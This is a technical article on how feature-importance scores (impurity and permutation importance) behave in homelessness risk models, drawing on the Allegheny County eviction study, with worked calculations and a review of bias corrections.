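# Feature importance in social-service risk models, and when time since last service stands in for the outcome

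## Risk models in social services and the Allegheny County eviction study

A risk model is a statistical model that gives each person a probability or a rank for a future event, such as using a homeless shelter within the next 12 months. Public agencies build risk models to decide who gets scarce help first. A county may have money to pay the rent arrears of a hundred tenants a month while several thousand face eviction. Agencies have traditionally chosen by waiting list, caseworker's judgement, or scored questionnaire. With a risk model, the agency ranks people from highest to lowest predicted risk and works down the list until the money runs out.

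Caseworkers, managers and the public then want to know what the ranking is based on. Analysts usually answer with feature importance, a score for how much the model relies on each input. In homelessness models, the highest-scoring input can be simply how long ago the person last used homelessness services. This result is harder for an agency to interpret than it looks.

### From records to a ranked list

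Social-service risk models use administrative data, the records that courts, shelters, clinics and benefit offices keep as they work. An analyst first sets a prediction date, the day on which people receive their scores. The features, which are the model's inputs, may include only what the agency knew by that day, such as a person's age or the number of eviction filings in the past two years. A recency feature gives the time from a person's last recorded event or service contact to the prediction date. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, and it comes from records after the prediction date. For homelessness, the label might be 1 if a person used a shelter in the 12 months after the prediction date and 0 if not. Analysts also have to decide what counts as one episode, a continuous period of homelessness or service use. For example, they could count two shelter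 stays a week apart as one episode or two.

Training means fitting a rule that links features to labels in past data, where both are available. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To build a decision tree, the algorithm tries many yes/no questions on the training data, such as "fewer than 400 days since the last shelter stay?", and keeps the one that best separates people who had the outcome from people who did not. It then splits each resulting group in the same way until the groups are small or further splits gain little. A new person's answers place them in one of the final groups, and their score is the share of people in that group in the training data who had the outcome.

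A single tree is unstable, because training it on a slightly different set of people can produce quite different questions. A random forest averages the scores of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data with only a few randomly chosen features available at each split. Boosting also combines many trees but builds them one after another, with each new tree correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. LightGBM and XGBoost are two popular programs for boosting.

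An agency with room for k people cares mostly about which people the model ranks in the top k. Precision at k is the share of those k people who go on to have the outcome. Recall at k is the share of all people with the outcome who are in the top k. The base rate is the share of everyone scored who has the outcome, which is also the expected precision of choosing people at random. Suppose 4,000 tenants receive scores, 80 of them later use a shelter, and 20 of those 80 are in the top 100. The base rate is 2%, precision at 100 is 20% and recall is 25%. The highest possible precision at 100 is 80%, because only 80 tenants use a shelter.

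The same arithmetic applies to problems other than homelessness. *Resource prioritization systems*, a tutorial from the Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) programme, uses these quantities to rank Chicago food businesses for a small team of inspectors, where k is the number of inspections the city can carry out. Precision over the entire list must equal the base rate, which the tutorial uses as a check for mistakes in the calculation.

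Testing must also account for the order of dates. Ordinary cross-validation holds back random slices of the data for testing, which with dated records can mean training a model on events from 2019 and testing it on events from 2017. DSSG's *Triage*, the guide to the software that the Allegheny County researchers used, addresses this with temporal validation. The analyst trains on earlier dates and tests on later ones, as in real use, then moves the prediction date forward and repeats the process.

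### The Allegheny County study

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, tenants who want help with rent arrears can phone a county helpline once they have an eviction notice. If they pass an eligibility screen, they join a first-come-first-served waiting list, often for months, and some lose their homes before their turn. Other tenants never call. Katy Collins, chief analytics officer at the county's Department of Human Services, says in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* that funding was winding down and the department wanted to direct what was left to the people who would benefit most.

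In *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) worked with the county on the narrower problem of predicting which tenants facing eviction are most likely to become homeless. Their approach scores every such tenant, whether or not the person has asked for help, so that the county can contact those ranked most at risk.

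The cohort, the group scored on a given prediction date, consists of tenants with an eviction filing or a court ruling in the previous four months, excluding anyone who is already homeless. DSSG's *Reducing Entry Into Homelessness through ML-Informed Rental Assistance*, the README file of the project's code repository, counts people as already homeless if they had contact with a homelessness service in the four months before the prediction date. As a result, the recency feature, which counts the days since a tenant's last homelessness episode, starts at roughly 120.

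The label is 1 if the tenant has at least one contact with homelessness services in the 12 months after the prediction date. Those services include emergency shelters, street outreach, transitional housing and rehousing programmes. The researchers judged each model on the 100 tenants it ranked highest because the county can help about 100 people a month.

The researchers computed around 7,000 features for each tenant and date, using data from January 2012 to August 2023 from eviction courts, benefit programmes, public housing, mental and behavioural health services, emergency rooms and child welfare. The number is large because each kind of event yields many features. From the eviction records alone, they took the days since the latest eviction, the number of evictions, the sum, minimum, maximum and average of rent owed, and the gaps between evictions. They also counted events over windows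 ranging from three months to five years, so a single shelter stay affects many overlapping features.

They then trained more than 5,000 model variants and tested them by temporal validation. For the prediction date of 1 January 2019, the newest training labels covered January 2018 to January 2019, and older 12-month label windows went back in three-month steps to January 2013. The models were then tested on predicting who became homeless between January 2019 and January 2020. The averages below exclude test dates during the COVID-19 eviction moratorium, when few people were facing eviction.

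| Way of choosing 100 tenants | Average precision at 100 | Lowest to highest | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.22 |
| LightGBM | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.19 |
| XGBoost | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Single decision tree | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Most recent homelessness service alone | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.21 | 0.17 |
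| Earliest eviction order | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Random draw (base rate) | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.02 |

About 20 people on each of the random forest's lists went on to use homelessness services, compared with 2 expected from a random draw. Ranking tenants by the age of their eviction order, the court order that lets a landlord evict, identified 3. Vajiac and colleagues use this ranking to approximate the existing waiting list. They report that the model did ten times better than the ranking, though the rounded figures in their table give about seven. The approximation is crude because the real waiting list includes only people who called.

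The row for the most recent homelessness service is the most relevant to feature importance. Without machine learning, the analyst selects the 100 tenants who used a homelessness service most recently, and 15 of those selections are correct. Fitting a model with the other 7,000 or so features correctly identifies about five more people a month.

Two other results in the table point the same way. Logistic regression did as well as the random forest, so there is little sign that complex interactions between features mattered much. The single decision tree also has exactly the same lowest and highest precision and recall as the one-column ranking. This could be a coincidence of rounding, but it would also be expected if the tree sorted mostly on the same column.

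The researchers tried several other rankings based on a single column, including the number of distinct county programmes a person had used, the total days spent in them, and the days since the person's last involvement with any county service other than homelessness services. All of them did worse than the date of the last homelessness service, so the type of service evidently mattered as well as how recent the contact was.

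The forest's lead over the one-column ranking is also small among people who neither applied for rental assistance nor received it. About 75 people in each cohort became homeless within the year, and about 50 of them were in this group. The forest's list included 28% of those 50, or about 14 people, and the one-column ranking included 23%, or 11 or 12 people.

### The most predictive feature

Vajiac and colleagues report that the most predictive feature was the number of days since the last homelessness episode, which is the same quantity the one-column ranking uses. Other features near the top were the number and length of past episodes, referrals to homelessness services, use of shelters and public housing, and the time since the last mental or behavioural health crisis. For the prediction date of 1 September 2021, tenants in the top 100 of the list were 31 times as likely as the rest of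 the cohort to have been homeless before.

The researchers do not say how they calculated which features were "most predictive", and they print no importance scores. There are several ways to calculate importance, and they can disagree. The README includes a step for exploring "important predictors" but gives no further detail. DSSG's *Looking for results*, a page of the software's documentation, shows that the program stores an importance score and a rank for every feature of every trained model, but it does not give a formula either.

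The researchers cite scikit-learn, a Python library, for their models. Its built-in score for random forests is impurity importance, which adds up how much the splits on a feature improve the trees. The finding is therefore probably based on impurity importance, at least for the random forest, but this is an inference from the library they cite.

The missing scores matter as much as the missing name, because a rank alone doesn't show how far apart the features are. In the documentation's worked example, which comes from a different project, the top-ranked feature has a score of 0.0129 and the tenth has 0.0093, so a feature can rank first without being far ahead of the next nine. The one-column ranking is better evidence here than the importance result because it shows directly how well the last service date predicts on its own, and it doesn't depend on the choice of formula.

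### The January 2019 cohort

The published figures for one cohort are detailed enough to show where the predictive power comes from. The cohort had 4,036 tenants on 1 January 2019, and 70 of them became homeless in the following year. Vajiac and colleagues report that 37.1% of those 70 had been homeless before, compared with 5.4% of the other 3,966. That is 26 people in the first group and about 214 in the second, so about 240 tenants had a history of homelessness.

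| Past homelessness on record | Tenants | Became homeless within 12 months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | about 240 | 26 | 11% |
| No | about 3,800 | 44 | 1.2% |
| Whole cohort | 4,036 | 70 | 1.7% |

Tenants with a past episode were about nine times as likely to become homeless as tenants without one. Few measurements in social services split a group that sharply. Yet roughly 89% of the people with a history did not return to homelessness services that year, and most of the people who did become homeless, 44 of the 70, had no history on record. (The forest was far worse at finding people in that position, as one would fear.)

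A caseworker who drew 100 names at random from the 240 tenants who had ever been homeless could expect about 11 of them to become homeless again. Choosing 100 tenants by the date of their last service found an average of 15 across the study's cohorts. The comparison is loose because it sets one cohort against an average of many, but it suggests that much of the recency feature's contribution comes from whether a tenant has any history of homelessness, and that the number of days adds less. About 94% of the cohort have no last episode to count from, so the feature first separates tenants who have a date from those who do not.

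### Other homelessness models

Models of this kind are no longer rare, but most of the research comes from the United States. In *Homelessness prediction models in high-income countries*, Stängl, Baniunaite and colleagues (2025) searched the literature in spring 2024 for models that predict homelessness among people who are not yet homeless, and found 15 studies covering 25 models. Thirteen of the studies are from the United States, including six from New York City. One is from Canada, one is from Australia, and none are from Europe.

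That count is a minimum, because the Allegheny study is not among the 15 and the review excluded models for people who are already homeless, which agencies also use. Allegheny County DHS's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023) describes one such model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment. Since August 2020, the tool has helped county staff decide who gets priority for supportive housing and rapid rehousing. The county last updated the tool in August 2025.

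Some of the models that Stängl and colleagues reviewed draw on military and veterans' records, others on health insurance files, welfare applications, unpaid utility bills or surveys of patients in emergency departments. The smallest study had 566 participants and the largest had data on about 2.5 million people. The time to the outcome ranges from one month to eight years. Fourteen of the 15 studies used some form of regression, and seven used other machine learning methods, including five that used random forests. Several teams tried the more complex methods but settled on regression because social workers could understand it and turn it into a points system.

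Past homelessness is among the most common types of predictor across these studies, alongside demographics, health and measures such as employment and debt. Doran and colleagues got a result close to Allegheny's when they built several models to predict homelessness within six months among 1,993 emergency department patients in New York City. For one model, they used a selection rule that penalises every additional predictor, and only homelessness history remained. The importance of past episodes is therefore not specific to one county's data warehouse or one type of algorithm.

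Little is known about how well these models work elsewhere. Only two of the 25 had been externally validated, meaning tested on people outside the data used to build the model. Only two studies reported calibration, which is whether, for example, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. An agency that copies a published model, or its list of important features, is relying largely on results from somebody else's records.

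### What a dominant recency feature might mean

When days since the last episode is the most important feature, the most favorable explanation is that it is a sound predictor. The problems that led a person to lose housing eight months ago, such as low income, illness or having no relatives with a spare room, probably still exist, but they are less likely to remain after eight years. If this explanation is right, the agency knew the date of the last episode on the prediction date, and the pattern holds for new people. Results from Allegheny County support this explanation. Of the 100 people whom the researchers flagged in real time in September 2022, 22 used homelessness services within a year.

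Leakage is a separate problem, in which training or testing uses information that would not have been available at the prediction date. For example, a shelter database might store only the latest contact for each person and overwrite it at every visit. An analyst who downloads it in 2023 and calculates "days since last contact" as of January 2019 would be using visits made after January 2019, which the model is supposed to predict. The feature would top any importance ranking and the test results would look excellent, but the model would fail in live use. Early in their own project, Vajiac and colleagues caught a leak in a field that recorded age.

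The remaining possibility is that the feature is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The county wants to prevent homelessness, but it records the use of homelessness services. Someone who sleeps in a car or on a friend's sofa and never uses a shelter has no past or future episode in the data. In the restaurant tutorial, a business that no inspector visits has a missing label, but in the Allegheny data, a person who becomes homeless without the county recording it gets a label of 0, the same as a person who stayed housed. Days since the last service contact may then predict the next contact very well, partly because both depend on who uses services. Even if the records are clean, the dates are in order, and the feature predicts shelter use well, the ranking can still miss people who become homeless but never go to a shelter.

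## Importance scores computed from decision trees

Impurity importance, probably the score behind the Allegheny County finding, takes almost no extra computing because the algorithm can record the improvement from each split during training. This is a large part of its appeal, but the method tends to overrate features with many different values, such as a count of days.

### How a tree chooses a split

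A tree starts with everyone in one group, the root. A yes/no feature gives the algorithm only one way to split that group. For a numeric feature, the algorithm sorts the values and tries a threshold halfway between each neighbouring pair, so 200 different values give 199 possible splits. It chooses the split that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed in outcome.

The usual measure of how mixed a group is, when the outcome is yes or no, is Gini impurity. If a share p of the group has the outcome, then

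G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

This is the chance that two random draws from the group, with the first person put back before the second draw, give people with different outcomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the group has it. The gain from a split is the impurity of the group minus the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size:

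gain = G(group) − w₁ × G(group 1) − w₂ × G(group 2)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the shares of people who go each way at the split. The gain simplifies to 2 × w₁ × w₂ × (p₁ − p₂)², so it is large only when the two groups have very different risks and neither group is tiny.

### One split in the January 2019 cohort

Suppose a tree for the January 2019 cohort first asks whether a tenant has any past homelessness on record.

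| Group | Tenants | Became homeless | Gini impurity | Share of tenants | Impurity × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 4,036 | 70 | 0.0341 | 1 | 0.0341 |
| Past homelessness | about 240 | 26 | 0.1932 | 0.059 | 0.0115 |
| No past homelessness | about 3,796 | 44 | 0.0229 | 0.941 | 0.0216 |

The weighted impurity after the split is 0.0330, so the gain is about 0.001, or 3% of the root's impurity. That looks small for a split that separates people with an 11% risk from people with a 1.2% risk.

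The number is small because the outcome is rare. Nearly everyone in the root has the same outcome, and the group of 240, at 11% risk, is more mixed than the root. Even if all 70 people who became homeless had been in that group, the split would have removed only 28% of the impurity.

A feature's rank depends on how its gain compares with the gains of other features, so a 3% reduction can easily be the largest in the model. Vajiac and colleagues also publish the cohort's breakdown by sex and race, which is enough to calculate the gains from two more splits. Women made up 61.4% of those who became homeless and 56.4% of the rest. Splitting the root by sex gains about 0.000006, and splitting it by whether the tenant is African American gains about 0.000003. The gain for past homelessness is roughly 175 times the gain for sex and 350 times the gain for race. A coin flip recorded for each tenant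 would gain about 0.000008 on average by chance, which is more than either sex or race gains at this node.

### From gains to a score

Splits further down the tree involve fewer people, so their gains count for less. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, write out the full calculation. For each node that splits on the feature, multiply the gain by the share of all training records that reach that node. Add up these products over the whole tree, then average over the trees in the forest:

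importance of feature j = (1/B) × Σ over trees × Σ over nodes splitting on j of (n_node / n) × gain

B is the number of trees, n_node is the number of records at the node, and n is the number in the whole training sample. The gain from a split among the 240 tenants with a past episode would be multiplied by 0.059. Programs often rescale the scores to add up to 1. With 7,000 features, the average score is then about 0.00014, so a score of 0.01 looks small but is about 70 times the average.

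Analysts sometimes use a cruder measure, the split count, which is the number of times the trees split on a feature. It counts a split of 4,000 people the same as a split of five. It is also biased toward features with many values, because a tree can split on days since the last episode many times along one path from the root, but on a yes/no flag only once.

Boosted trees usually come with a gain score as well, calculated in a similar way. But each new tree is fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, so the gain is the reduction in the program's own measure of error, not in the Gini impurity of the original outcomes. Gain scores from a boosted model and a random forest are therefore not on the same scale, even when both come from the same data.

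Software errors can also affect these scores. The scikit-learn release notes *Version 1.9* (June 2026) report that the library's standard gradient boosting had been scaling impurity values incorrectly under its default setting, which led to unexpected trees in some cases. The boosted models in the Allegheny table were built with LightGBM and XGBoost, which are separate programs.

### More thresholds, more lucky splits

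Even when a feature is unrelated to the outcome, splitting on it can appear to help by chance. The algorithm can split a yes/no flag in only one way, but it can try hundreds of splits on a number with hundreds of values and keep the best.

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the effect with simulated data. Each data set had 120 cases, a yes/no outcome and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. In the first experiment none of the features had any connection with the outcome, so a fair score would have been equal for all five on average. Over 1,000 runs, Gini importance instead strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories, because they allow more possible questions. Two categories can be divided into two groups in only one way, but four can be divided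 in 7 ways, ten in 511 and twenty in 524,287.

In the second experiment, the two-category feature did help predict the outcome. At the strongest setting, the probability of the outcome was 30% in one category and 70% in the other, a very large difference for social data. Gini importance still failed to identify the feature. Its average score was only slightly higher than when the feature had been useless.

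The bad splits also make the forest less accurate. The best possible error rate at that setting is 30%, but the standard forest got 40% of new cases wrong. An alternative forest, which uses a statistical test to pick each feature before looking for a threshold, got 34% wrong when each tree was trained on a random sample drawn without replacement.

The problem persists in samples much larger than 120, such as a county's records. *Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) proves that when no feature carries any signal, the chance that the first split uses a continuous feature instead of a categorical one approaches 100% as the sample grows. Adding people gives the continuous feature more distinct values and so more possible thresholds, while a yes/no flag still has only one.

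Importance scores can also be biased for features that do affect the outcome. In one example, the outcome is the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and random noise, all with the same variance. The two features should each receive half the total importance, but the continuous feature's share approaches two thirds as the sample grows. Once a branch has split on the two-valued feature, every later split in that branch has to use the continuous one, which therefore gets the credit for fitting the noise. The proof assumes independent features and trees that grow until no impurity is left, so it can't be used to work out how large the bias was in Allegheny County's forest.

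Days since the last episode and a flag for ever having been homeless are an extreme case of such a pair. An analyst has to enter something for tenants with no past episode, and might use 9,999 days. Splitting at 9,000 days then divides the tenants exactly as the flag does. In the January 2019 cohort, the days feature could also offer up to 239 other thresholds, so its best split on the training data never gains less than the flag's. A tree would choose the flag only if the two tied or if the forest's random selection of features left out the days. A forest with both features will therefore tend to assign more importance to the days, even if the dates are pure noise and only ever having been homeless matters.

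### Scores from the training data

The standard calculation uses the same people to choose a threshold and to measure how good it is. The measured gain is never negative, so a useless feature's score can only increase.

*Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, an example in scikit-learn's documentation, trains a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It adds two columns of random values to the data, one with a different number for every passenger and one with three categories. The column of random numbers ranks among the most important features. The forest is 100% accurate on its training data and 81% accurate on other passengers, so it has clearly memorised a good deal of noise. Zhou and Hooker added a random column to US census records and predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The random column ranked third out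 of 14 features.

The days feature has the same weakness. If the algorithm searches enough dates, it will probably find a stretch where several of the 26 tenants who became homeless again happen to fall close together, and the score will include that coincidence as if it were a real gain.

Bootstrap sampling, the usual way of giving each tree its own training data, makes the problem worse. It draws people at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Strobl and colleagues ran an ordinary test of association on features unrelated to the outcome. The test gave the expected results on the original samples but found too many associations on bootstrap samples, especially for features with many categories.

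### Deep trees and leftover impurity

Small groups near the bottom of a deep tree are the easiest to split by luck. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved a limit on the total score that noise features can be expected to collect. The limit is proportional to

d × log(n × p) / m

where d is the depth of the tree, n the number of records, p the number of features and m the smallest group the tree may create. Deeper trees and smaller final groups both raise it. In a simulation with 200 records, the scores of the noise features dropped sharply as the authors raised the minimum group size from 1 to 50.

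In the worked split for Allegheny County, 97% of the root's impurity remains after the question about past homelessness. If the tree keeps growing until every group has only one outcome, all of that 97% is added to the features' importance scores, however unpredictable the remaining cases are. Vajiac and colleagues tried single trees with depths from one split to no limit, so this problem could be much larger in some of their models than in others.

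But the days feature can use only part of the leftover impurity. About 34% of the root's impurity is among tenants with a past episode, and 63% is among those without one. Tenants without a past episode all have the same placeholder value for days since the last episode, so no tree can split them on it. Age and the amount of rent owed vary across the whole cohort, so trees can use them to fit noise in either group. The bias therefore inflates the importance of the days feature relative to the flag, but it inflates the importance of quite a few other features more. If the ranking did come from impurity importance, the days feature came first despite that disadvantage, which is modest evidence in its favour.

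### Corrected scores

The natural remedy is to measure gains on people whose records were not used to build the tree. A random forest already has such records, because each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out about a third of the data. But recalculating the impurity on these "out-of-bag" records hardly helps because, as Li and colleagues point out, dividing any group in two almost always lowers its impurity a little, even when the split is unrelated to the outcome.

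Zhou and Hooker's solution is to combine the two sets of records. If p is the share with the outcome among the training records in a group and p′ is the share among the held-out records, they replace the Gini formula with

G′ = 1 − p × p′ − (1 − p) × (1 − p′)

A split now raises its feature's score only if the difference found in training reappears in the held-out records. For a feature unrelated to the outcome, agreements and disagreements between the training and held-out records cancel out on average, and Zhou and Hooker prove that the feature's expected score is zero. In the census data, the random column had ranked third, but its score fell to nearly zero.

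Li and colleagues show that the standard score is the covariance, in the training data, between the outcome and the part of the tree's prediction that comes from splits on the feature. Their corrected score is the same covariance calculated on the held-out (out-of-bag) records.

*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduces a third method, which is almost as fast as the standard score. It builds on an older idea, in which artificial features that resemble the real ones but carry no information are used to estimate the bias, which is then subtracted from the real features' scores.

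Two simulations tested these corrections on hard cases. Zhou and Hooker generated 1,000 records with ten features. Only one feature, a yes/no flag, affected the outcome, and it only moved the outcome's probability from 45% to 55%. The first two columns of results give the flag's average rank, where 1 is correct and 10 is last. Li and colleagues used 50 features and chose five real ones, meaning those that affect the outcome, from the features with the fewest distinct values. The last two columns give the chance that a real feature scores higher than a noise feature, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

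| Score | Rank of the flag, depth 3 | Rank of the flag, depth 10 | Real above noise, shallow trees | Real above noise, deep trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard impurity importance | 4.10 | 10.00 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Zhou and Hooker | 1.39 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Li and colleagues | – | – | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Nembrini and colleagues | 1.64 | 1.93 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

With deep trees, the standard score ranked the only useful feature last in all 100 repetitions, which is much worse than picking at random. All three corrections do clearly better there, but the third's results vary between simulations: it does nearly as well as Zhou and Hooker's in one and barely beats guessing in the other. Both teams designed their tests to be as hard as possible for the standard score, so the difference may be smaller on an ordinary data set. Zhou and Hooker also criticize Li and colleagues' score for lacking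 a proof that it is unbiased, though the two teams' scores perform about equally well in practice. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, identifies what the out-of-bag corrections have in common and reports that Shapley values for trees, another popular way to assign credit, are also biased when computed from the training records.

Conditional inference forests, which Strobl and colleagues recommend, grow the trees differently. They first test which feature is associated with the outcome and only then look for a threshold in that feature, so extra thresholds no longer help a feature get chosen. Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of ranking features on 22 classification data sets in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, and their version of this forest came fourth. They judged each ranking by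 how well other models predicted with its top features. A ranking can do well by that measure without dividing the credit correctly between two features that carry much the same information.

However, the tests are slow. Milletich and colleagues found that searching every threshold instead of a limited set made fitting 1.9 to 10.8 times slower and left the quality of the predictions almost unchanged.

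Li and Melikechi's remedy is much simpler. They add a tiny random number to every categorical value before training, so that a flag of 0 or 1 becomes, say, 0.00003 or 0.99996. The original categories remain easy to tell apart, but the flag now has as many thresholds as a continuous feature and can gain importance from fitting noise in the same way. They tested this on simulated data in which each yes/no feature was closely correlated with a continuous one. With a simple linear outcome, the chance that a real feature outscored a noise feature rose from 0.71 to 0.86 for random forests, but only from 0.76 to 0.78 for XGBoost. On 51 real data sets, the added noise made almost no difference to predictive accuracy.

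They had noticed the problem in records of 306 patients with bladder cancer. The stage of the disease, which doctors know to be a strong predictor of survival, had a median rank of 36 among 425 features. With the noise added, its median rank was 1.

The trick would be easy to apply to a flag for past homelessness, and it would remove the unfair advantage that the days feature gets from its many thresholds. It would not settle which of the two features should be credited with the importance, because the days feature still contains all the information in the flag.

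Scikit-learn, the library that the Allegheny researchers cite, applies none of these corrections by default. Its documentation warns that the built-in scores can mislead for features with many distinct values, and the June 2026 release did not add a debiased version. An agency that receives a standard importance chart should therefore assume it is uncorrected unless the analyst says otherwise.

### What a high score supports

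Even a perfectly debiased impurity score describes only one fitted model. If days since the last episode has the highest score, splits on that feature lowered impurity more than splits on any other feature in the forest the program trained on these records.

The gain depends on the square of the difference between the two groups' risks, so it doesn't show which group has the higher risk. It would still be 0.001 if the 240 tenants with a history had a 1.2% risk and everyone else had an 11% risk. A caseworker who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether a recent episode raises or lowers a tenant's risk score. To show this, the analyst has to report the actual risk in each group or plot the model's predictions against the number of days.

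The ranking does not identify causes either. A tree splits on whatever separates the outcomes in its training data, and the date of a shelter stay could do that because the stay itself did harm, or because low income and illness led to both the old episode and the new one. The ranking also depends on which other columns the analyst included. If the analyst removed the days column and retrained the forest, the flag's score would probably rise sharply, even though nothing about the tenants had changed.

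## Permutation importance and related history features

Permutation importance measures how much worse a finished model predicts after an analyst shuffles the values of one input. Unlike impurity importance, which describes how the algorithm built a forest, it works for any type of model, including logistic regression. Leo Breiman introduced the method in his 2001 paper on random forests. Its results are hard to interpret when several columns contain much the same information, as the history columns in a homelessness model do.

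### The calculation

The analyst needs a trained model and a set of people whose records played no part in the training.

1. Score everyone with the model and measure the error.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each person gets a randomly chosen person's value for that feature and keeps their own values for all the others.
3. Score everyone again with the same model and measure the error.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one.
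5. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, write Breiman's score as a sum over people. Dividing by the number of people, N, gives the average rise in error:

importance of feature j = (1/N) × Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ*)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

For person i, yᵢ is the outcome, f(xᵢ) is the prediction from the original record, and f(xᵢ*) is the prediction from the same record with a shuffled value for feature j. L is the loss, such as the squared difference between outcome and prediction. For random forests, Breiman tested each tree on its out-of-bag records, so the analyst needs no separate test set.

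Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after scrambling a feature by the original error instead of subtracting one from the other. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling it doubles the error. They also replace random shuffles with an average over every possible pairing of one person's value with another person's record. That would take about 16 million predictions for the 4,036 tenants in the January 2019 cohort. A faster version splits the sample in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves.

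### The choice of metric

The size of a feature's importance score, and sometimes its rank, depends on how the analyst measures error. AUC measures overall ranking accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen person who did not. Vajiac and colleagues consider AUC less meaningful than precision at 100 for an agency with a fixed number of places.

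A hypothetical model for the January 2019 cohort shows how far these two measures can diverge. Suppose a yes/no flag puts the 240 or so tenants with past homelessness at the top of the list, and the number of days since their last episode determines only their order within that group. Suppose also that this order is perfect, so the 26 tenants who become homeless again fill the first 26 places. Precision at 100 is then 26%. Shuffling the days column makes the order within the group random, so the top 100 contain about 11 of the 26 and precision drops to about 11%.

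AUC falls by only 0.01. It compares each of the 70 tenants who became homeless with each of the 3,966 who did not, about 278,000 pairs in all. Only about 5,600 of those pairs (26 × 214) are within the group of 240, and a random order gets half of them wrong. The days column is therefore vital when measured by precision at 100 but close to useless when measured by AUC.

The reverse can happen with a feature that sorts people in the lower part of the list, where nobody will get help. An importance chart is therefore hard to use unless it is labeled with the metric. Precision at 100 is the obvious choice for the county, but it is coarse because each percentage point is one person. Extra shuffles can't make up for having only about 20 correct selections.

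### Two identical columns

Days since the last episode, number of episodes and total days homeless all come from the same service records. A tenant with no past episode has a placeholder in the first column and zeros in the other two. Tenants with long histories often have high values in several columns. In the September 2021 cohort, Vajiac and colleagues found that the 100 highest-ranked tenants were 34 times as likely as the rest to have ever stayed in an emergency shelter, and had spent 28 times as many days homeless.

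The extreme case is easy to work out. Suppose columns A and B are identical, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the outcome equals their shared value plus random noise. One model averages the columns, so its prediction is 0.5A + 0.5B. Shuffling A replaces a person's value x with somebody else's value x′, which moves the prediction by 0.5(x′ − x). The noise is unrelated to the shuffle, so the squared error rises on average by

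0.25 × E(x′ − x)² = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5

E means the average. The average of (x′ − x)² is 2 because the variance of the difference between two independent draws is the sum of their variances. By the same calculation, B also scores 0.5. If the analyst shuffles the two columns together, so that each person gets both A and B from the same other person, the prediction changes by the full x′ − x and the error rises by 2, which is twice the sum of the separate scores.

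Suppose the analyst deletes A and retrains the model. The new model puts all its weight on B and predicts exactly as well as before, so the refit importance of A is 0. The refit importance of B is also 0, because a model retrained without B predicts just as well.

A model that uses only A matches the averaging model's prediction for every real person, but its permutation scores are 2 for A and 0 for B. The two models are equally accurate, so which one is produced can depend on the algorithm. A single tree may use whichever column comes first in the file, while a random forest considers only some of the columns at each split and so tends to use both.

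Each column's score shrinks further as more copies are added. If a model spreads its weight evenly over k identical columns, each scores 2/k², which is 0.22 for three columns and 0.02 for ten. With thousands of features built from overlapping time windows, a model could depend heavily on shelter history while every shelter column scores close to zero.

Fisher and colleagues call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. They propose reporting the range of importance across all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. In the two-column example, the range for A is 0 to 2 even if the weights can't be negative. A high minimum means that every good model relies heavily on the feature, and a low maximum means that analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. They applied the method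 to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them were probably not its dominant factors.

Fisher and colleagues worked out the calculation for linear and kernel regression. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) notes that other researchers have since done so for random forests, but also shows that existing importance measures calculated over the whole set of good models are unstable.

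### Impossible records

Shuffling one column also produces records that could not exist. If a county scores people who left a shelter as recently as last month, shuffling can assign 40 days since the last episode to a person with no past episodes and zero total days homeless. No such record appears in the training data, so the prediction depends on how the algorithm happened to build the model. A tree that first checks whether the last stay was fewer than 400 days ago puts the record in a high-risk group, while a tree that first checks for any past episodes puts it among low-risk tenants and may never use the 40 days.

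These contradictory records are common. In the January 2019 cohort, about 240 of the 4,036 tenants had a date to count from. A random shuffle gives about 226 of those dates to tenants who have never been homeless, and gives the placeholder to about 226 tenants who have. That makes about 450 contradictory records, or 11% of the cohort. Only about 14 of the 240 tenants receive another real date. In a model that also includes the number of episodes, the importance score therefore depends mostly on how the model handles contradictions, and hardly at all on whether 150 days is riskier than 1,500.

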